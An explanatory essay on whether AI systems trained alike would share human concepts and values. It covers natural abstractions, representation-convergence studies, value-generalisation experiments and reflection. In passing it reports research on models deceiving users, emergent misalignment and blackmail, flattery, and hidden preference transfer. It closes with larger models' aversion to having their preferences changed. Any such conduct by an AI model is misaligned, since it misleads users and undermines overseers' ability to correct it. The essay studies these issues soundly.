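In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that trained AI systems will want things nobody intended. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would like ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, and sex with contraception. Similarly, even if we knew how developers trained an AI system, we could predict little about what it would want in new circumstances.

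Pope replies that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build reward circuits. Each person then learns from those circuits during life. Someone who eats ice cream gets a reward for the sugar and fat and wants more, which is the normal effect of reward. A modern child who likes ice cream is a new learner trained in the city from the start, not one trained to hunt gazelles and then moved there.

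According to a summary of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that evolution could not attach a reward to genetic fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. He sees this as another difference from language models, which do have concepts of human values.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the biology in much the same way. In its account, DNA builds a brain that rewards eating fatty food, and the animal then learns which prey tastes best. But Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to those who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Other defenders of the analogy regard evolution and individual learning as two levels of training. A language model arguably has two levels as well, since it adapts to its prompt after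 pretraining.

Pope's reply greatly weakens the example of ice cream. Anyone who knew that our brains reward sugar and fat could have come close to predicting our taste for it, even though knowing only that evolution favours reproduction would not have been enough. Developers choose an AI system's rewards and can change them when they see bad results. The example still shows that a proxy can fail when circumstances change. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition for our ancestors, but stopped being one when people learned to make sweets. A developer's reward may stop matching its purpose in the same way.

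The example is much weaker evidence of how a learner generalises from rewards that were correct. People who refuse an addictive drug are better evidence, because they learned during their own lives to reject something their reward circuits would favour. The maze agents are better still, because researchers knew exactly what the agents had been rewarded for.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and which animals reproduce, and most modern breeds rarely attack people. According to the essay, this success might not extend to a superintelligent dog, which could replace humanity with more devoted owners. Breeders have to wait for useful mutations, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly.

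In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models. This may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI system has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it would have to learn about human pain in some other way, perhaps without feeling any sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the real history of empathy is probably more complicated. They add that culture shaped human values by acting on brains of a particular kind, so raising an AI system like a child wouldn't necessarily give it a child's values. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations illustrate this, because the same caregiver had a lasting effect on only one of their two designs.

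## Whether different minds form the same concepts of good

If a value is a pointer to a concept in a learner's world model, two learners can share the value only if they share the concept. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that raising an AI system like a child would give it a child's values. We can also doubt that the system would form a child's concepts, which on this view it would need before it could have those values.

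### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed an optimistic answer, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three claims:

- Most physical systems have compact summaries, which contain everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- Many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.
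- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but we need only its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Chaos is one reason to expect that a few quantities can summarize a system in this way. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions soon grow until we know nothing about where in the box any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer can use only these.

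Each claim could be false while the others are true. The world might have compact summaries that people have mostly missed. Networks might also agree with people only because they learned from people, and then their agreement would be little evidence about the world. Wentworth therefore planned to calculate the summaries from physical simulations and then check whether trained systems use them.

People care about trees, cars and one another, and rarely about the states of individual particles. If the hypothesis is true, other minds will have concepts of the things we care about. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that they will have our concept of good, which is a way of judging those things.

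### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when translation between two minds is guaranteed. A latent is a quantity that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each has a latent that accounts for the whole connection between those parts. Alice wants to be sure that anyone could work out her latent from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. She can be sure of this if, and only if, her latent meets two conditions:

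- Mediation: once you know the latent, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part on its own is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Suppose the two parts are an apple's colour and softness. Ripe apples are always some shade of red and soft to varying degrees, while unripe ones are green and hard. Within each group, an apple's shade gives no information about how soft it is. Alice's latent is ripeness. It mediates because it explains the whole connection between colour and softness, and it is redundant because either a look or a squeeze is enough to tell whether an apple is ripe.

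Bob has never thought of ripeness. He notes the exact shade of each apple and predicts its softness from that. Alice's concept of ripeness still translates into Bob's terms, because anyone who knows an apple's exact shade can work out whether it is ripe.

Bob could also have used exact softness as his latent. Alice's latent therefore has to be recoverable from colour alone and from softness alone, which is the redundancy condition. If she sorted apples into green, light red and dark red, her latent would still mediate between colour and softness, but Bob couldn't reconstruct it from softness alone.

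Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee weakens as the errors grow. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once we know the temperature, the details of one region give almost no further information about a distant one.

Many parts of the world have no natural latent. If colour and softness were only loosely related, nothing you could infer from either alone would fully explain the connection. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts. It guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information, so a Bob who stores thousands of shades would have to do more work before he could want ripe apples as such. Wentworth and Lorell expect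 minds with limited capacity to use natural latents anyway, since these contain the least information needed to explain the connection, but they offer this as an intuition without proving it.

### Whether concepts depend on the observer

Values depend on concepts, but what a learner values can also affect which concepts it forms. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, in which an agent can flip any square. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the edge. If both have limited memory, the first will probably develop concepts of top and bottom and the second concepts of middle and rim, even though both see the same board in the same way. An agent with plenty of memory might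 need none of these concepts, because it could store a separate instruction for every square.

The essay concludes that minds share concepts almost entirely because they have similar senses, limits and goals. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but only because some of them wanted to and spent years studying it.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that none of this counts against it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but found both concepts useful once they became capable enough. Agents with different goals can also form the same concepts, provided their goals require fairly general abilities. On this view, any environment has a fixed set of natural concepts, and a narrow agent such as a player of the grid game uses only a few of them. The defender accepted that if highly capable agents with different goals failed to converge,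 this would be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis.

This reply defends the hypothesis by limiting it to very capable minds, which makes it hard to test on the small agents that researchers can train cheaply. Another commenter replied that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. This argument applies more directly to language models, which similarly have to predict what people write.

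### Convergence that may not last

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that concepts converge in the same way as animals' bodies. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies although their ancestors were very different, because both have to move fast through water without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, partly because they have no spine. Likewise, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures and constraints, and try to do similar things. When these differ, the concepts may differ too.

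Some of the pressures that shape a mind's concepts are nearly universal. Every mind has limited memory and time, so it gains from compressing what it knows. Describing an apple exactly would take around 10^25 numbers, but treating it as a single object often takes only its position, momentum and a few others. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic and our concept of an object. Aliens of about our size might also have concepts of containers and tools, but they would need to study us to learn the concepts of money and promises.

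The essay's main example comes from computer vision. Networks that classify photographs usually agree with human labels on ordinary pictures. But someone who searches for a slight change that makes a network classify a picture of an apple as a toaster will find one, and to a person the changed picture still looks like an apple with a little noise. Searching for the picture that the network scores as most apple-like also produces something people wouldn't recognise. The network's concept of an apple matched ours on the pictures it was likely to be given and differed elsewhere.

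According to the essay, Fort and colleagues greatly reduced this gap by giving networks each picture at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers. Attacks on these networks made changes that people could understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. The photographs still came from the internet, so the humanlike concepts depended on a constraint on the learner as well as on the data.

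A small mismatch between concepts can matter a great deal to a learner that searches hard for what it values. Suppose the robot's concept of an apple agrees with the farmer's, except that the robot rates 1 object in 10,000 as more apple-like than any real apple. If the robot examines randomly chosen objects and takes the most apple-like, it makes a mistake whenever they include one of the misjudged objects.

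| Objects examined | Chance that the robot's choice is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A test on a few hundred objects would probably find nothing wrong with this robot.

One reader objected that the new hypothesis is hard to distinguish from Wentworth's. If learners need to share only the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, nearly all minds share them. The two hypotheses then differ only in how much else learners must share. In the vision example they did have to share something else, since the ordinary classifiers were already good at their task. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that sorting photographs is too narrow a task to require the natural concept of an apple.

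### How similar networks' representations are

Researchers have looked for convergence by comparing networks' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. Two inputs are similar for a network if their lists are close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. One reason it gives is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are adequate for all of them.

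Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. They scored each pair of models by the share of these neighbours that matched. Better language models had higher scores, even though many of the vision models had never learned from text. They note that different senses may capture different information, which would limit this convergence. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

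Later tests made the result look weaker. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the original comparison used only 1,024 pictures. In a set that small, both models may pick the same neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. One pair of models scored 0.135, or 1.35 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Their score fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million pictures.

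For a photo of a car, for example, the vision model can find a car in the same pose in a large set, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models did not show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, made of warmth for a tick and echoes for a bat.

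Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores by chance, because their representations contain more numbers and because researchers search more of their layers for the best match. To correct for this, they measured how much similarity remained after shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the distances between inputs. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure based on which inputs are neighbours. More capable language models were therefore more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together, but this trend was much weaker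 for how far apart they place them.

The correction may have removed some real convergence as well. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues found that it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models, and that they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, larger models still tended to be more similar after correction. They also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the measure, which becomes stricter in larger datasets because ten neighbours among millions are much closer than ten among a thousand. Whether representations are converging as a whole therefore remains open, but the agreement between vision and language on broad categories has held up in all these tests.

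Some of the similarity between networks comes from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 after training. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to architecture and common patterns in the text, which it says can explain the similarity without a common model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what models are converging on.

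None of these experiments tested a moral concept. They also compared models that had learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. Both hypotheses predict that such models will agree at least roughly, so we can't use the results to decide which is right about minds that learn from different data.

### The case for a natural concept of good

In the 2026 *Dialogue* on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI researcher davidad argues that language models found one at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gabriel, the other participant, thinks that neither people nor models have found one.

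Davidad argues that, in practice, the most efficient way for a model to become good at planning is to learn nearly every human concept and then correct those concepts by finding more coherent explanations. He counts good among them, so he thinks a model can go beyond reproducing human opinion about what is good. He admits that models still deceive their users, which he blames on reinforcement learning and hostile instructions. A student who understands differentiation also makes mistakes in exams, but they are different from the mistakes of a student who doesn't understand it, and the first student is much more likely to improve with practice.

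Gabriel replies that people's moral judgment is reliable only close to everyday experience, and that models' judgment is even less coherent, because their answers contradict each other when a question is reworded. He also thinks a model can learn our understanding of good more easily than what is good. Similarly, the robot could learn either what the farmer wants or what she would praise. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar representations need not be about the same thing.

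They then consider whether morality could be like integration in mathematics. The concept of an integral is simple, but calculating one can take many different tricks, and davidad expects that aliens would know mostly the same ones. Gabriel answers that if morality were like this, we would have an agreed definition of it and whole classes of solved problems. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He suggests that rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare might be early solutions of this kind. Gabriel objects that these rights come with so many qualifications that we plainly don't understand them.

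The comparison with area shows that a natural concept could exist even if we have no definition of it. But people who calculated areas by different methods got the same answers and could check them by measuring. Moral questions have no comparable check, so it is hard to know whether a model that departs from human opinion has corrected the concept or changed it.

Davidad's own evidence is weak. He regained his confidence over a year of talking to language models about the subject, and he says people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Gabriel warns that anyone who spends so long with models will come to think more like them. Davidad partly agrees, and says he would have stayed away from them if he had cared most about keeping his judgment sound.

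He also cites emergent misalignment, in which models that learned to write insecure code became malicious in other conversations. This is better evidence, because the models must have had a representation that connected insecure code with hiring a hitman. The experiments in which training on ethical advice reduced blackmail support the same conclusion. But these models had all read what people write about good and bad behaviour, so the representation could be the human concept.

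If models have found a single natural concept of good, their moral judgments should also depend little on the language of the question. One commenter reported that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more moralising answers about drug use in Russian than in other languages. This is only an anecdote, and different judgments need not come from different concepts. The Aztecs may have approved of human sacrifice partly because they believed it sustained the gods. Correcting that belief could have changed their judgment without changing what they meant by good.

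Gabriel and davidad name some possible future evidence. Gabriel would be impressed if people reliably solved coordination problems, found answers to old dilemmas, such as euthanasia, that became common knowledge, or divided morality into parts in a way that moral experts accepted. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic dilemmas will be gone by 2032. Agreement alone wouldn't settle the matter, since people might come to agree because they all consult similar models.

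### Good as a concept of social primates

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that human morality evolved in intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. All human cultures share that background, so they might converge on similar ideas of good. Intelligent aliens that lived like ants, in colonies of close relatives around one queen, might form different ones.

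Another commenter replied that this confuses moral instincts, which determine what motivates us, with moral concepts, which we use to classify things. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they have concepts of both.

A mind can have a concept without the matching instinct. An antlike alien could learn what we call fair by studying us, as people learned what the honeybees' dance means. But this reply doesn't address the objection, which was about the concepts a mind would form without studying us. In the grid game, each agent formed the concepts that its own goals required. A species that never had to bargain with strangers might have little use for a concept of fairness.

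The conditions for a natural latent make the question more precise. If the two parts of the world are the moral judgments of two societies that have had no contact, good would be a natural latent when it could be worked out from either set of judgments alone (the redundancy test) and explained everything the two sets had in common. Both societies might condemn unprovoked killing but disagree about blasphemy and the treatment of animals. Only what they agreed on could pass the redundancy test, and that would probably be much less than either society means by good. If the antlike aliens replaced one of the human societies, very little might pass, perhaps some rules about keeping agreements.

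A language model's training text is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, so it needs a concept of good to predict them, even if that concept would be useless to a mind elsewhere. One defender of natural abstractions roughly agrees. The defender guesses that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on the human concept of good, but thinks it may be a natural abstraction for a mind trying to predict humans.

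Claude Opus 3, an older model, led some people to believe that training can find a general concept of good. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that the model may be genuinely good, but warns that its concept of good could still differ from ours, as the vision networks' concept of an apple did. If so, the model could give excellent advice on ordinary dilemmas but choose badly if someone relied on it to pick the best of a million plans for society. If the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, a more capable model should understand it better. However, one reader of the dialogue pointed out that a model may know what good means and not care.

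## Whether different minds trained alike would come to want the same things

Two minds can share a concept of good when only one of them cares about it, just as a good con artist understands trust at least as well as an honest person does but uses that understanding to cheat people. Suppose minds A and B keep the values they had after seeing only red, ripe apples. A gives a ripe green pear 0.8 and a red ball 0.2, while B gives the pear 0.1 and the ball 0.9. Even if they agreed about every fact in the orchard, A would still prefer the pear and B the ball.

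Different language models share many concepts. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used rotations to align the representations of five models from four organisations, including one that was not a transformer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models that had each learned a single, different language. In *SharedSAE* (2026), 88 of the 90 internal features examined could each be given one description that fitted all four models, and strengthening a feature pushed every model towards the same concept. But the paper cautions that two models may use the same feature differently when they make predictions. To compare values, researchers have to give different models the same training and see what each comes to prefer.

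### Training on one value and measuring the others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of this kind in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and preferring reversible actions. They trained separate copies of four base models, each copy on a single value. The models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

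The researchers used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate 5,000 answers that expressed the value. In direct preference optimisation, it learned to favour whichever answer in each of 4,000 pairs expressed the value better. Existing collections had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values.

They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values favored different actions, and scored each copy from 0 to 1 on how closely it followed each value. If training on honest feedback raises a model's score for avoiding a preachy tone from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so the effect is 0.25. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the model loses a quarter of its score, so the effect is −0.25. On average, training on a value closed 26% to 42% of that value's gap, depending on the model and method, and had smaller effects on the other values.

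Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could have predicted these side effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order throughout. In a better method, they had the base model write answers that supported or opposed each value, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity between the two. They counted two values as similar if these differences pointed in similar directions. The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. No method based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second differently from how training on the second affects the first.

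How a model represents acting on a value is therefore a much better predictor of what else it will learn than the value's wording. The same measure helped predict how firmly a model would hold several values at once. The researchers trained 64 copies on sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated those values. Copies that represented their six values similarly were more likely to return to those values afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43.

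The maps of which values are similar to which were much the same in every model, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. The effects of training also agreed, though much more closely when the method was the same:

| Comparison | Rank correlation between the effects of training |
|---|---|
| Different models, same method | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Same model, different methods | 0.60 to 0.69 |
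| Different models, different methods | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The results varied little among the four models but considerably between the two training methods. The methods also used different data, which may explain part of the difference between them.

These results are good evidence that the four models relate values to one another in similar ways, so that training on one value also strengthens the same others in each model. They are weaker evidence about very different minds, because all four models are transformers that learned from overlapping collections of human text. Another Qwen model also wrote the 5,000 answers for each value and the test scenarios, and judged the results. Some of the agreement may also arise because certain values are easy to strengthen whatever a model trains on.

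The study also compares changes in the models' values rather than their final values. Two models can respond to training identically and remain as far apart as before, like minds A and B after a green apple.

### Differences in seed, size and architecture

We can order the differences between minds by how much of the learner they change. From smallest to largest, they are a different random seed, a different architecture or size, different earlier training, and different innate drives and senses.

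In the maze experiments, the seed alone could change whether an agent pursued a colour or a shape. The seed has some effect in language models too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

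The random seed used in pretraining may matter more than the one used in fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, and their final losses were all within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In every training example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. On new examples that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference.

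Most of the models did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The cause was the internal map of the world that each model had formed in pretraining. When Yang and Park copied the map from one of the best models into two poor ones, the poor models' accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Copying the good model's behaviour had no such effect. The experiment tested angles between cities rather than values, but it shows how two models with the same design and training can generalise differently.

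Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied something closer to values in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a small language model, the teacher, to favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those sequences, which contained no mention of animals. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

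| How the student's original model differed from the teacher's | Students that favoured the animal more than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

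When students learned from numbers, a student identical to the teacher usually picked up the preference strongly, while one that differed only in the order of its pretraining data picked up much less. Changing the architecture as well made little further difference. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, students identical to the teacher had no consistent advantage. The details of a learner may therefore matter most when the training data convey a preference only through patterns that another network would not pick up.

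When training teaches a clear lesson, quite different architectures can generalize it in nearly the same way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. Four of the models were transformers, and the fifth, Falcon Mamba, was not. The researchers converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The converted rates on the two topics fell close to a single straight line for all five models.

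Suppose the line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 31%. These numbers are invented, but the real lines fitted well in all 14 pairs of topics, including some in which the models had learned to flatter users rather than give unsafe advice.

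Mukherjee and colleagues could also predict a model's behaviour from a line fitted to the other four models. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% in unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo, which carried unsafe advice over from extreme sports to medicine much less than the others did. Its line had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the rest.

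The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Training only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. As in Liu and colleagues' study, changing how a model was trained could matter more than changing the model.

Models that behave similarly can differ in the internal causes of that behaviour. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that control misaligned answers in four model families. Patterns from Gemma and Qwen reduced misalignment in other families, but those from Llama had little effect elsewhere, even though the other families' patterns affected Llama.

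### What a learner brings from earlier training

A model's earlier training affects the values it ends up with, even when every model gets the same later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which studies reward models, the networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. They built some from Llama and others from Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. They had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

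Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pretrained models already showed the same difference. In one run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

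A prior's influence should fade this way, although the Qwen result shows that it can fade very slowly or incompletely. Christian and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. That is plausible, but Llama and Gemma also differ in architectural details, so the comparison can't completely separate the two causes.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also varied the later training in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained two base models with each combination of two sets of feedback and two algorithms. In the test, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks what a speaker thought of it. The model chose the speaker's answer from replies such as "terrible" and "not amazing", and the researchers used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to informing the listener, being kind, and seeming both informative and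 kind. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, but the base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm did.

This result may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that the training method mattered more than the model. Liu and colleagues measured how far training moved each value, while Murthy and colleagues measured the balance of values at the end. A model's starting point can strongly affect the final balance without affecting how far training moves each value. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect of starting points. A model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

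Other studies compare finished models, which have not all received the same training. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions were more alike in larger models. The paper suggests this is because the models learned from overlapping text. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), most leading models resemble the same human value profile, which lies at the socially approved extreme of what people report. When *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) moved from abstract questions about values to concrete conflicts, an average of 7.8 out of 10 models shifted a given value's priority in the same direction.

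But models that agree on general questions can still disagree about particular decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred values from choices about patients' care and found substantial differences between leading models, with no evidence that the models varied less than a panel of physicians. When finished models do agree, training on similar text may be only part of the reason, since their developers also want many of the same things from them.

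### Different drives and senses

We can learn very little from language models about minds with different innate drives, because "the same training" is ambiguous for such minds. Suppose the farmer gives two robots one point for each apple, but the designer of the second robot has also built in half a point for touching anything smooth. An apple earns the second robot 1.5 points and a smooth pebble earns it 0.5, so it has a reason to collect pebbles that the first robot lacks, even though the farmer treats both alike.

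A learner's senses can affect what it comes to want, even when the rewards are identical. Ripening apples give off a gas called ethylene, and a robot that could smell it might learn to want ripe things as easily as a robot with a colour camera learns to want red ones. Both would fill their baskets in training, and neither would be rewarded by mistake.

The closest experiment is Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation of a caregiver, but they built in the relevant difference between their two designs. The human evidence is also indirect, since people have different upbringings but share most of their innate drives.

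The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that, for a sufficiently capable AI system, training matters more than design. Its main reason is that few kinds of mind work well, so competent systems will tend to have similar concepts and perhaps similar values. On this view, GPT-3 should not behave very differently from an older type of network that predicted text equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues' results with Falcon Mamba give this some support. But both networks in the comparison have the same objective, predicting text, so it doesn't test what would happen if two minds had different rewards built in.

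### Whether reflection would bring minds together

Even if training left two minds with different values, they might come to agree by reflecting on those values. One argument for this is that we sometimes change our moral views for reasons that would have persuaded us earlier, had we heard them. When someone has thought longer about a moral question and already knows our arguments, we also tend to move towards their view more than they move towards ours. Both tendencies would be odd if moral views were as arbitrary as a taste for ice cream. If reflection leads people who start with many different views to agree, it may do the same for at least some other minds.

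Reflection could leave people with different values, lead them to agree on values peculiar to human beings, or lead them to agree on values that many other minds would also accept. Supporters of convergence consider the second outcome the least likely, because it requires a reason why reflection would unite people with each other but not with other minds. One such reason is that people share a brain design, with innate rewards for company and approval. They also copy one another, which can produce agreement without deeper insight. Evidence from people alone therefore can't show how far convergence would extend beyond humans.

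*Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues instead from the practical demands of living together. It imagines that octopuses had built a civilisation capable of inventing modern AI, which would have required factories, worldwide trade and a way for vast numbers of strangers to trust one another. The essay expects that this would have given the octopuses reasonably human values, since growing cooperation resembles the growth of people's moral concern for others.

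This argument predicts that minds A and B would agree on rules but not on the value of fruit. Both would benefit from a ban on stealing from each other's baskets. They could also benefit from trade. Suppose each has a basket of five ripe green pears and five red balls, which it values at 5 in total. If A trades its balls for B's pears, A values its new basket at 10 × 0.8 = 8 and B values its own at 10 × 0.9 = 9. Both are better off without having changed what they want. Such a bargain can look like moral agreement while each side needs the other, but it may end if one becomes strong enough to take everything.

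The essay concedes that a civilisation devoted to paper clips might also cooperate very well, and leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later work. It also predicts that AI systems will become powerful before the pressure to cooperate has time to make them wise.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, making a mind more intelligent doesn't guarantee better values. Suppose Mind B becomes far more intelligent and works out exactly how its training went. It learns that it wants red things only because every apple in the orchard happened to be red, and that the farmer has no use for balls. B can understand all this and still want a red ball, because the ball still has the property B wants.

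The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. It could be true even if every model in Liu and colleagues' study responded to training in the same way, and even if most intelligent minds turned out kind. It does rule out the claim that intelligence alone must lead every mind to the same goal.

*Nature < Nurture for AIs* replies that values are made of concepts, and suggests that if the need to function well leads different minds to the same concepts, it should also lead them to the same values. But tasting fruit can correct Mind B's predictions, not its wish for red balls. Something else, such as further training or a need for Mind A's help, would have to push B's values towards A's.

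### The standards that reflection begins from

To reflect on its values, a mind needs some standard for deciding which to keep. It can question that standard too, but only by using other standards it already has. The values A and B end up with therefore depend on how each judges possible changes to them. The table assumes that the farmer meant to reward ripe fruit and that both minds know this.

| Standard that both minds apply | Mind A comes to want | Mind B comes to want |
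|---|---|---|
| Accept a change only if it serves what I want now | Mostly ripe things | Mostly red things |
| Make my values simpler by dropping the weaker one | Only ripe things | Only red things |
| Want what the farmer meant to reward | Ripe things | Ripe things |
| Give equal weight to everything that went with reward | Ripe and red things equally | Ripe and red things equally |

Under the second standard, reflection moves the minds further apart. One raises the value it places on a ripe green pear from 0.8 to 1, while the other lowers it from 0.1 to 0. Under the last standard, they agree completely, but on something the farmer didn't want. A shared method of reflection can therefore make minds converge without giving them good values.

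Larger language models seem to lean towards the first standard, at least in the choices they report. *Utility Engineering* asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures, particularly when the reversal concerned something they cared about strongly. The paper points out that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

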